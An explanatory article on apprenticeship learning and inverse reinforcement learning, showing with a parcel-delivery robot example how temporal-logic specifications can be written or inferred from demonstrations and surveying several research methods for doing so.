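# Apprenticeship learning guided by interpretable specifications

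## What apprenticeship learning is, and what a logical specification adds

Apprenticeship learning trains a machine to do a task from examples, without written instructions or a hand-made score. A person or program, the demonstrator, does the task one or more times, and an agent, the learner, trains on the recordings. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) treats "apprenticeship learning", "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as names for one framework. It distinguishes methods that reproduce how the demonstrator acts from methods that try to work out why. The second group usually infers a reward function, a numerical score that the demonstrator's behaviour seems to maximise, and then trains the learner on that score. The inference step is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

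Such a score is hard to read and cannot express some ordinary instructions. Several research groups have therefore put a specification between the demonstrations and the reward. A specification is a formal but readable statement of what the behaviour must do or avoid.

### A robot, a parcel and a wet floor

Take a robot in a building of four squares.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | shelf | wet floor |
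| **South** | start | door |

The robot must collect a parcel from the shelf, then reach the door, and never cross the wet floor. It moves one square at a time, never diagonally. It picks up the parcel when it enters the shelf square, and the run ends when it reaches the door. The shortest correct route goes from the start to the shelf, back to the start, and then to the door. Going from the shelf to the door over the wet square takes as many moves, so preferring the shortest route does not rule it out.

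Researchers model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state is the learner's record of the present situation, which for now is only the square the robot occupies. An action is a move, and transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. A real robot may slip, but we assume this one always moves as intended. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or move, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory from the demonstrator.

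### The classic loop

The standard form of the method comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It was motivated by the fact that showing someone how to drive is far easier than writing down a reward function for driving well. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could both drive, but neither could confidently write such a function, because it would need exact weights for following distance, speed, choice of lane and many other factors.

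They assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 and w holds the weights. For the robot, three features are enough: whether it is at the shelf, at the door, or on the wet floor. The discounted sum of each feature over a run, averaged over many runs, gives a vector μ(π), called the feature expectations of the policy π. The expected discounted reward of π is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected reward whatever the weights.

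The loop then runs as follows.

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature averages, μ_E, from the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy for the learner and compute its averages too.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy the learner has found so far by the largest possible margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + t for each earlier policy π.
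3. If t is no larger than a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise train a new policy that is optimal for the reward w·φ, compute its averages, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The first pass for the parcel robot can be worked out by hand. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrator reaches the shelf after one move and the door after three, so its averages are 0.9 for the shelf, 0.729 for the door and 0 for the wet floor. Suppose the learner's starting policy takes the wet route. Its averages are the same for the shelf and door, but 0.81 for the wet floor. The two policies differ only on the wet floor, so the reward that best separates them is a penalty of −1 on that square alone, with a margin of 0.81. The learner then trains with that penalty as its reward.

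When the loop stops, some mixture of the learner's policies has feature averages within ε of the demonstrator's. Using the mixture means picking one policy at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each run and following it throughout. The mixture's expected reward is also within ε of the demonstrator's for any true reward weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng stress that this holds even if the loop never recovers the true reward. They also prove that the loop stops after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to k/((1−γ)²ε²), and that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. The bound on demonstrations is very loose. For three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 287,000.

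In practice, far fewer were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the loop on simulated grids of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, about a tenth of which carried a reward. Each move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They compared the loop with three methods that copied the demonstrator directly. One repeated the recorded action in any square the demonstrator had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule of action per block. The loop came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations. The square-by-square copier needed many more, because it had to learn an action for each of 16,384 squares, while the loop only had to learn a reward over 64 blocks. The block-by-block copiers never came close, because one rule per block cannot express a good route. The comparison somewhat favours the loop, since its features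 lined up exactly with the true reward and it used an exact planner that already knew how the grid behaved.

Copying has a second problem outside such grids, because situations never repeat exactly. Abbeel and Ng point out that a driver's recorded path is useless in different traffic. In their driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). Judging by eye, the loop reproduced each style. The weights mostly made sense, with collisions weighted −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one. But in the fifth style, the driver just held the middle lane and ignored the other cars, and the weight on collisions was +0.009, which would imply a slight preference for crashing. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that their theory does not guarantee anything about the weights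 themselves.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

This matters to anyone who hopes to use the inferred reward to understand what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) repeats two criticisms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from earlier work on teaching machines ethical behaviour: that people find the resulting rewards hard to understand and correct, and that rewards cannot represent some goals with a complicated order in time.

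If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which includes useless ones like this. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that the usual constraints still allow a uniform reward and that a solver may well return one.

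Less obvious cases are more likely to mislead a reader. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero at the end of the run, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the discounted additions cancel, except for a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy does not change. For example, if Φ is 5 at the shelf and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, the robot earns an extra 4.5 for entering the shelf square and loses 5 for leaving it. These cancel after discounting (4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0), but someone reading the reward table could easily conclude that the robot should linger at the shelf.

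*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. If the learner sees an optimal policy in full, including every tie between equally good actions, it can narrow the reward down only to the set of rewards with the same optimal policies. Any reward in that set is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but not necessarily in a different one. If a move succeeds half the time, for example, a reward of 1 for trying and a reward of 2 for succeeding have the same average value, so observing behaviour can't distinguish them. If better wheels raise the success rate to 90%, the first is still worth 1 on average, but the second is worth 1.8. The paper proves that, wherever the dynamics differ, a reward learned in this way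 can be "essentially unconstrained". The result depends on letting the reward vary with where a move ends up. The setting is also idealised, with finite environments and demonstrators who behave exactly as the model assumes.

More demonstrators help to some extent. Kim and colleagues take several imperfect ones, each with a declared limit on how far from optimal it may be, and keep only the rewards that respect every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set of rewards, and they give conditions under which the set strictly shrinks, for instance when the new demonstrator has a tight enough limit and visits situations that no earlier one covered. But the declared limits have to be correct. The uniform reward also always remains in the set, because every demonstrator is optimal under it, so Kim and colleagues have to add further criteria to exclude it.

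### What a reward without memory cannot express

More data does not resolve the second complaint. The rewards above are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, or on the current transition. Suppose some Markovian reward over the four squares makes the robot's correct route better than going straight to the door. Let v be the reward for stepping from the start to the door, and c the discounted reward for one round trip from the start to the shelf and back. Going straight to the door earns v and the correct route earns c + γ²v, so c + γ²v − v must be positive. A second round trip changes the total by γ²(c + γ²v − v), which is also positive. The same argument applies to every further trip, so the best policy moves between the start and the shelf forever and never delivers anything.

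Abbeel and Ng's loop has this problem. After the first pass the reward only penalises the wet floor, so the new policy can go directly to the door without losing any reward. The next separating reward puts about +0.65 on the shelf, −0.75 on the wet floor and −0.12 on the door (negative because the demonstrator gets there later than the learner does). Trained on this reward, the learner shuttles. Choosing "straight to the door" with probability 0.81 and "shuttle forever" with probability 0.19 for each run gives feature averages of 0.9, 0.729 and 0, which are exactly the demonstrator's. The gap is then zero, so the loop stops with its guarantee satisfied, but no run delivers the parcel. The guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features, and "parcel before door" is not one of them. Copying actions also fails here, since the demonstrator left the start square once to the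 north and once to the east, and a copier that knows only the square will go east without the parcel half the time.

Tasks outside the small building example can have the same problem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that, under several natural definitions of a task, there are tasks that no Markovian reward captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the position. Another has just two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. There are two acceptable ways to do this, but any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states, because an agent can combine optimal policies state by state. They also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small artificial environments, 200 for each setting, and in nearly all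 settings some of the sets had no matching reward. They give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward when there is one and reports failure when there is not. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markovian reward is sufficient for three classes of task (those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and those that depend on what could happen).

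We can easily fix this for the parcel robot by having the state record whether the robot holds the parcel. But someone has to know in advance to record that, and for a longer task the list of things to remember soon becomes hard to write by hand.

### Writing the task as a formula

With temporal logic, we can write down the order of events and derive the memory from it. Formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state. Here they are *parcel* (the robot is at the shelf and picks up the parcel), *door* and *wet*. Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators for time. Signal temporal logic (STL) does the same for measured quantities such as distance and speed, and applies its operators over a time interval I, such as the next 60 seconds.

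| Operator | LTL | Meaning in LTL | STL |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G_I φ: φ holds throughout I |
| eventually | F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F_I φ: φ holds at least once in I |
| next | X φ | φ holds at the next step | none |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds at some point, and φ at every step before it | φ U_I ψ: the same, with ψ falling inside I |

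The robot's task becomes

(¬door U parcel) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬wet

or, in words: stay away from the door until you have the parcel, reach the door at some point, and never be on the wet floor. A shorter formula, F(parcel ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬wet, looks equivalent and is not quite. It allows a robot to call at the door first, fetch the parcel and come back. In the four-square building the run ends at the door, so nothing hangs on the difference, but in a larger one it might.

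### From formula to automaton

Any LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that changes state according to which propositions are true at each step. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a standard type called a deterministic Rabin automaton. For the parcel task, four internal states are enough: *no parcel*, *carrying*, *done* and *failed*. The automaton starts in *no parcel*. Reaching the shelf moves it to *carrying*, while reaching the door or the wet floor moves it to *failed*. From *carrying*, the door leads to *done* and the wet floor leads to *failed*. Once in *failed*, the automaton stays there. LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, so we imagine the robot standing at the door forever after it finishes. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton is in *done* infinitely often and in *failed* only finitely often.

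Running the automaton alongside the building's MDP gives a new MDP, called the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a square and an internal state. From (s, q), action a leads to (s′, q′) with the same probability as it led from s to s′ before, provided q′ is the state the automaton moves to from q when it reads the propositions true in s′. Every other combination has probability zero. Four squares times four internal states make 16 pairs, of which the robot can reach eight. The start square now appears as two different states, (start, *no parcel*) and (start, *carrying*), so the policy can go north from one and east from the other. A reward of 1 for the move from *carrying* to *done*, and 0 otherwise, is Markovian on the pairs, and with any γ below 1 it makes the correct route optimal.

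A reward machine is closely related. It is a finite-state machine that gives a reward on each of its transitions. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example almost identical to the parcel robot. Its machine has one state for fetching the mail, in which nothing earns a reward, and one for delivering it, in which delivery does. Some methods learn the machine from data. According to *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023), when rewards are discounted, the best policy on the product needs only the current pair of states, which amounts to a policy with finite memory in the original building.

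A reward machine with a single internal state can express any Markovian reward, as *Reward Machines* (2020) shows. More internal states add loops, sequences and conditions, but no finite machine can keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a place. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, object that such constructions enlarge the problem the learner has to solve. They leave the MDP unchanged and score the whole trajectory.

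### Robustness, by hand

That score is the robustness of an STL formula. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its absolute value grows with the margin. Every basic statement in STL has the form f(x) > 0. For example, "within 0.2 m of the shelf" becomes 0.2 − distance > 0, and its robustness at any moment is the value of 0.2 − distance. A few rules give the robustness of formulas built from these statements. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

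Suppose a robot on a real floor is 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 m from the shelf at four successive moments. For the requirement "eventually within 0.2 m of the shelf", subtracting each distance from 0.2 gives −0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The largest value is 0.1, so the trajectory satisfies the formula by 10 cm. At the same moments, the robot is 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 m from the wet floor. For the requirement "always more than 0.3 m clear", subtracting 0.3 from each distance gives 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The smallest value is −0.1, so the trajectory violates this requirement by 10 cm. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the lower of their scores, −0.1.

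The full task in STL might read F≤60 (near shelf ∧ F≤60 near door) ∧ G≤120 (clear of wet floor), where F≤60 means "at some moment in the next 60 seconds" and G≤120 means "at every moment in the next 120 seconds". A near miss and a large failure both make the formula false, but they have different robustness values. Robustness is still a crude summary because it depends on a single sample. A robot that strays 10 cm too close to the wet floor for an instant scores the same as one that does so for the whole run. Margins in different units, such as metres and metres per second, also aren't comparable. Puranic and colleagues rescale all values to a common range, which requires knowing the possible extremes in advance.

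### Inferred or given

A specification can be an input to apprenticeship learning or its output. Kasenberg and Scheutz's program infers one from demonstrations by searching for a short LTL formula that fits the recorded behaviour better than it fits random behaviour. The comparison is essential because a formula such as "always true" fits every demonstration. They tested the program in two simple simulated domains. A person can try to check the resulting formula against what the demonstrator meant, though how well people do this is a question for experiments.

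Puranic and colleagues have a person write the STL formulas instead of inferring them from demonstrations. The program computes the robustness of each demonstration, ranks the demonstrations by it and builds a reward from the ranking. They tested this on simulated robot arms. A demonstration that falls short of the specification, such as a clumsy run that brushes the wet floor, is still useful because the program can use the formula to identify it as a bad example, whereas Abbeel and Ng's loop would train the learner to match it. A written formula is still limited by the person's grasp of the task, just as an inferred one is limited by the demonstrations behind it.

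## Inferring a temporal logic formula that explains the demonstrations

Suppose someone has recorded a few correct runs of the parcel robot, but nobody has written down the formula. A program then has to search for a formula that explains the runs. A useful formula holds in the demonstrations and fails in most of what the robot would do if it moved at random. The second condition is needed because "always true" also holds in the demonstrations, as do many weak statements such as "reach the shelf or the door at some point". The formula also has to be short enough for people to read.

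### Counting the steps that break the formula

Kasenberg and Scheutz score a formula by adding up the penalties for its violations in the demonstrations, then subtracting the total penalty that a policy picking every action at random would incur over the same number of runs. Lower scores are better. The formula "always true" is never violated, so it scores zero. Any formula that the demonstrator follows better than a random policy does has a negative score, so it ranks above "always true".

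The simplest cost would be 0 for a run that satisfies the formula and 1 for a run that doesn't. But then a robot that clips the wet floor once would score the same as one that never leaves it. Kasenberg and Scheutz ask how many time steps one would have to delete from the run before it satisfied the formula, and they discount later deletions. The violation cost of a trajectory τ is

Viol_φ(τ) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t in N,

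where N can be any set of time steps whose deletion makes τ satisfy φ.

If p is false at steps 1 and 3 of a run (counting from 0) and true at all other steps, deleting those two steps makes the run satisfy "always p". With γ = 0.9, the cost is 0.9 + 0.9³ = 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. If p were false at every step, the cost would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the largest possible. A parcel robot that crosses the wet floor at step 2 incurs a cost of 0.81 for breaking "never be on the wet floor". Some violations can't be fixed by deleting steps. If the robot goes straight to the door and stays there, no deletion will make it fetch the parcel, so the program assigns the maximum cost.

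To find the expected cost of a random policy, the program takes the product of the MDP and the formula's automaton and adds a choice at every step. Either the automaton reads the new state as usual, or it stands still and the run pays 1, which amounts to deleting the step. The expected cost V of being in state s with the automaton in state q then satisfies

V(s, q) = average of min{γV(s′, q′), 1 + γV(s′, q)}.

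The average is over the policy's actions and the next states s′ they lead to, and q′ is the automaton's state after reading s′. The program applies this equation repeatedly until the values converge. This works only if the environment's transition probabilities are already known.

### What happened, and what the demonstrator was trying to do

A recorded run is finite, but an LTL formula describes an infinite one. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore assume that the demonstrator acted at random after the recording ended, though they concede that this is probably wrong. Assuming instead that the demonstrator kept trying to obey the formula being tested would artificially lower the cost.

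They define two versions of the score. The state-based version uses only the states the demonstrator visited. It takes the minimum cost of deletions along those states, adds the expected cost of acting at random from the last state, and subtracts the cost of acting at random from the start.

This ignores the difference between trying and succeeding. If a demonstrator attempts something very unlikely at every step, the demonstrations will mostly show failures. The action-based version therefore uses the recorded actions, so the demonstrator gets credit for failed attempts too. For each combination of environment state and automaton state in the demonstrations, the program records which actions the demonstrator took and builds a policy that chooses evenly among them. In combinations that the demonstrations never reached, the policy acts at random. The program then computes the policy's expected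 violation cost and subtracts that of a fully random policy.

### Searching for a good fit in few symbols

Each formula gets a second score, the number of symbols in it. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not say how much extra fit is worth one more symbol. Their program keeps every Pareto efficient formula, one that no other formula in the same search beats on both scores. The user has to choose from these formulas.

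The search uses a genetic algorithm, which treats formulas as trees of operators and propositions, swaps branches between good candidates, makes random changes and keeps the best results. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran it 20 times, each for 50 generations of 100 formulas. They note that the number of formulas grows exponentially with length, so such a search is likely to find simple formulas that fit reasonably well but miss complex ones that fit better.

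They also allowed only formulas that begin with "always". No such formula can express the parcel task. If "always φ" holds for a run, it also holds for every later part of that run. But the last part of a correct delivery, in which the robot stands at the door, does not satisfy "stay away from the door until you have the parcel".

### SlimChance and CleaningWorld

Both experiments, from 2017, used tiny simulated domains. SlimChance has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time and otherwise to the bad one, while "don't try" always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator's formula was "always good". In three runs of ten steps each, the demonstrator chose "try" at every step and reached the good state once.

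With the state-based score, 18 of the 20 searches returned "always false" and only two returned the true formula. Both formulas have two symbols and scored −0.314, so one success in three runs was not enough to distinguish the real goal from an impossible one. With the action-based score, the true formula was efficient in all 20 searches, although "at every step, good now or at the next step" fit better (−0.940 against −0.462 for the true formula). It fit better because a step that is good by luck also meets the requirement for the step before it. The true formula stayed in the efficient set because it is shorter, with two symbols against five.

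In CleaningWorld, a robot with a small battery vacuums a dirty room. The domain is deterministic, with 77 states and five actions. The intended formula was "at every moment, keep vacuuming until the room is clean". In three identical demonstrations, the robot vacuumed twice, recharged, vacuumed twice more, recharged again and stopped with one unit of dirt left, so the room was never clean. Even so, all 20 searches returned "always clean" and "always eventually clean", with either version of the score.

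None of them returned the true formula. The search generated it but discarded it because "always eventually clean" is shorter (three symbols instead of five) and fits slightly better (−75.16 against −75.11 on the action-based score). Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas, particularly "always clean", describe the behaviour better than the true formula because they lead to the same runs. That is plausible for "always clean", but a robot could satisfy "always eventually clean" after any delay, so that formula leaves out the urgency.

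In CleaningWorld, the action-based search took about 9 hours on average, and the state-based search took more than 5. The time for each round of the cost calculation grows with the square of the number of states, so Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. They did not train a policy from any formula they inferred. They also say that a reward function could represent the goal in both domains, and that IRL would probably find it faster. The experiments therefore show that the search can recover a readable goal from very few runs, but they do not show a benefit from using it.

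### Formulas from templates

In 2018, two papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS treated the search as a probability problem. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, did without a model of the environment by allowing only formulas that join three kinds of clause with "and".

| Kind of clause | Form | In the parcel task |
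|---|---|---|
| Something that must always hold | G a | G ¬wet |
| A subtask to complete | F b | F door |
| An order between two subtasks | ¬b U c | ¬door U parcel |

A clause about subtasks can also be conditional, applying only if, for example, the place in question is accessible. A person supplies the propositions and sorts them into possible constraints and possible subtasks, so the program only has to select which clauses belong in the formula.

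The method infers the formula with Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a prior probability for each formula by the likelihood of the demonstrations if that formula were the true one. The prior includes each possible constraint and each possible subtask with probability 0.8. For the order of subtasks, Shah and colleagues tried three priors. One puts all the subtasks in a single sequence, another allows several independent sequences, and the third allows branching trees.

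The true likelihood would depend on the environment and the demonstrator, which are both unknown. Shah and colleagues instead treat each clause of a formula as an independent, fair coin flip, so a run would satisfy all N clauses by chance with probability 1/2ᴺ. Each demonstration that satisfies a formula therefore multiplies that formula's weight by 2ᴺ. The factor is 1 for "always true", which has no clauses, and 8 for the three-clause parcel formula. After five demonstrations that satisfy it, the parcel formula outweighs "always true" by 8⁵, or 32,768, to 1. A demonstration that violates a formula counts against it, and Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation cancels four successes.

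So extra clauses count in a formula's favour as long as the demonstrations satisfy them, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz penalise every extra symbol. The coin flips only roughly approximate random behaviour, because a clause about a hazard in a far corner, which the robot would almost never meet by accident, gets the same factor of 2 as a clause that is hard to satisfy. But some reward for strictness is necessary. When Shah and colleagues tried a likelihood that ignored the number of clauses, the program favoured simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but carried little information.

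The program draws 10,000 sample formulas from the resulting distribution. In a simulated navigation task, an agent had to visit five points and avoid five threats whose positions changed between runs. It had to visit three of the points in a fixed order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable. Inference took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. An earlier program, TempLogIn, which needs negative examples as well as positive ones, had not finished after 24 hours when searching for formulas of five clauses.

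*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), a longer version of the same work, describes the more demanding test, in which six participants set a real dinner table 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. The participants had to keep clear of a centrepiece, put out the pieces that the meal required, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the prior that allows several independent sequences, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the branching prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra rule, that the fork goes down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but the participants followed it in all but four of the runs.

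The 2021 version notes that such extra rules don't lead to incorrect behaviour. A robot that follows the fork rule still sets the table properly, but someone who used the formula to judge other people's table settings would reject some good ones.

The choice of prior also mattered in the simulations. When the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, inference with the branching prior came closer to the true formula from few demonstrations, but it had not recovered the exact formula after 30. Inference with the prior that used independent sequences did recover it.

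### Measuring the odds of success by chance

The other NeurIPS paper, *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), goes back to comparing the demonstrator with random behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object that Kasenberg and Scheutz's calculation is slow even with two states and two actions. SlimChance, which is that size, took about six minutes with the action-based score.

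Their own method needs only two numbers for each formula φ. One is the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, p. The other is the probability that random actions would satisfy it, r. They apply the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution that assumes nothing beyond the known facts, here the demonstrator's success rate. With n demonstrations, the probability of the formula is then roughly proportional to exp(nD), where

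D = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

D measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from chance. If that rate is below chance, the formula gets probability zero.

For "always true", p and r are both 1, so D is 0. If all five demonstrations satisfy a formula that random actions satisfy 10% of the time, D is ln 10, or about 2.30, and the formula is 10⁵ times as probable as "always true". If only four of the five satisfy a stricter formula that random actions satisfy 1% of the time, D is 0.8 × ln 80 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.99), or about 3.19. The stricter formula is then about 80 times as probable as the first, so a single failed demonstration does not rule out the correct formula.

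The expression doesn't penalise length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that, as a consequence, if each formula in a series is stricter than the next and the same demonstrations satisfy all of them, the strictest is always the most probable. At the extreme, the most probable formula would be "do exactly one of the five recorded runs". The list of candidates has to exclude formulas like this, so the result depends heavily on who writes the list.

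The same result speeds up the search. The program orders the candidate formulas by implication and works from the strictest to the loosest. Because r takes a lot of computation, the program computes it only when more demonstrations satisfy a looser formula than satisfy the stricter ones before it.

They tested the method on a small grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. The robot already had the formula "avoid lava and recharge". A human operator wanted to add the rule "do not recharge while wet" and gave five demonstrations. From 930 candidates, the program picked a formula that expresses exactly this rule. The formula requires that whenever the robot is recharging and has ever been in the water, it has visited a drying tile since it last got wet. The search took about 95 seconds and computed r for 172 of the candidates.

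The paper also has an example that favours formulas over rewards, which Kasenberg and Scheutz's experiments lacked. The group used IRL to learn a reward for "recharge and avoid lava" on a similar grid, and with a discount factor of 0.69 this reward produced the right behaviour. When they removed one recharging tile, the same reward made a path through the lava the best one, though the formula would still have forbidden it. However, this example uses a single grid, which the group chose to make the point. In the experiment with the inferred formula, they stated without proof that some routes satisfy both rules, and they did not train a policy on the formula.

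### Chance events and a wider search

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) explain in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that, when the environment is unpredictable, the maximum-entropy model lets the imagined demonstrator choose actions as though it could foresee later accidents. The model therefore suits only environments without chance, or demonstrators who fix all their moves in advance. On a windy grid, it would not predict that a demonstrator who has slipped will correct course.

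Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's replacement lets each action depend only on what has happened so far. It can also learn from failed demonstrations. In their example, the wind blows the agent off course and it never reaches the yellow tile, but its attempted moves still show that it was heading there. Kasenberg and Scheutz's action-based score uses the same idea, but the new method expresses it as a proper probability. Calculating this directly would require tracking every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. The method instead stores them in a compressed graph whose size grows only linearly.

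This still leaves the list of candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, remove it (this is Ameesh Shah, not one of the Shahs behind the dinner-table study). Their method, DISS, searches over automata of any size and gives each one an energy,

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · h(φ).

Here h is the surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a demonstrator pursuing φ would produce the recorded runs. The weight θ sets how much extra size is acceptable for a better fit, a trade-off that Kasenberg and Scheutz left to the user. DISS looks for the automaton with the lowest energy by repeating three steps.

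1. Draw a small automaton that agrees with the current list of successful and failed runs. The list starts empty.
2. Work out how a demonstrator with that task would behave, and find the points at which the real demonstrations depart from it most surprisingly.
3. Invent a run that branches off at such a point, switch its label from success to failure or the other way round so that the real demonstrations look less surprising, and add it to the list.

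For example, suppose the current automaton encodes only "recharge and avoid lava". The demonstrator slips into the water and then makes a detour to a drying tile, although a direct path to a recharging tile is open. The detour is odd if the automaton is right. DISS therefore labels the direct path as a failure, and the next automaton has to be consistent with that label.

On an eight-by-eight grid, with lava and recharging already known, DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds from a single unfinished demonstration. With two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge of the task, it needed more rounds but still did better than both simpler searches. The runs took 353 and 542 seconds, mostly for planning. Both automata included the rule about drying off before recharging.

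The automata differed from the true one in places where the grid gave no evidence. If two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in an environment, no demonstration there can distinguish them without outside knowledge. For example, if the task forbids a kind of tile that the grid doesn't contain, DISS cannot learn the prohibition.

### What each method needs and how it goes wrong

The three original methods differ most in what a person has to supply.

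| | A person supplies | The program returns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | propositions and transition probabilities | a set of formulas that trade fit against size | a formula that is too simple, or no result in reasonable time |
| Shah and colleagues | propositions, already sorted into constraints and subtasks, and the three templates | a probability distribution over formulas | extra rules that record a habit |
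| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | propositions, a way to compute the odds under random actions, and a list of candidates | the single most probable formula | the best candidate on a list that lacks the true one |

Anyone reading "always false" will see that the search has gone wrong, but a habit such as placing the fork first looks like a reasonable rule, and only someone who knows the task can reject it. A distribution over formulas helps, because a version without the fork rule may be nearly as probable. A program that returns one formula doesn't show such alternatives, and its answer may look just as convincing when the true formula was never among the candidates. All three methods also depend on which propositions are defined, so none can find "never be on the wet floor" if nobody has defined *wet*.

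### When someone labels the runs

The comparison with chance is necessary because demonstrations are examples only of what to do. If someone also supplies runs that break the rules, the formula "always true" can be rejected because it accepts them. Shah and colleagues tested this in the 2021 version of their work, using 24 simulated air-combat missions that an expert had judged against three objectives. On held-out missions, the inferred formulas had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Neural networks scored between 0.48 and 0.53, mostly because they always predicted the most common outcome. With only 24 missions, this result is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

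In this model, a failed run carries less information than a successful one. A formula with N clauses can fail in 2ᴺ − 1 ways, so a failure rules out the formulas that accept the run but barely favours any of the rest over the others. The inferred formulas still included irrelevant clauses. For example, the formula for "destroy the assigned target" also required the pilots to shoot down every enemy aircraft, which *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* calls seemingly unnecessary.

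Much of the recent work starts from labelled runs and leaves out the demonstrator's decisions. A common approach describes an unknown formula of fixed size as a set of yes-or-no variables, such as "the third symbol is *until*", and passes them to a general-purpose logic solver. If no formula of that size agrees with all the labels, the program tries a larger size, so the first formula it finds is the shortest. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) extends this approach to recordings that may contain errors.

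In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) let the program choose which runs a teacher labels. The program builds every formula up to a certain size and keeps those that agree with the labels so far. It then takes its current best guess and another remaining formula, constructs a run on which the two disagree, and asks the teacher whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas and often many others. If no such run exists, the two are equivalent, and the program drops the second without asking.

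One of their examples is close to the parcel robot. The target formula requires a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between. The program found it after 16 labelled runs with a hint in ordinary language, and after 20 without one. Across 36 target formulas, it found the right one every time when it compared all the rivals. This took an average of 6.2 questions after ten initial labelled runs, or 2.5 when the runs had to be possible in a given environment, even with as many as 5.1 million candidates.

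The guarantee holds only if the true formula is within the size limit. The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the target formula, so the counts do not show how many questions would be needed with a human teacher or how often that teacher would answer wrongly.

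## Choosing between rival explanations when demonstrations are few, noisy or suboptimal

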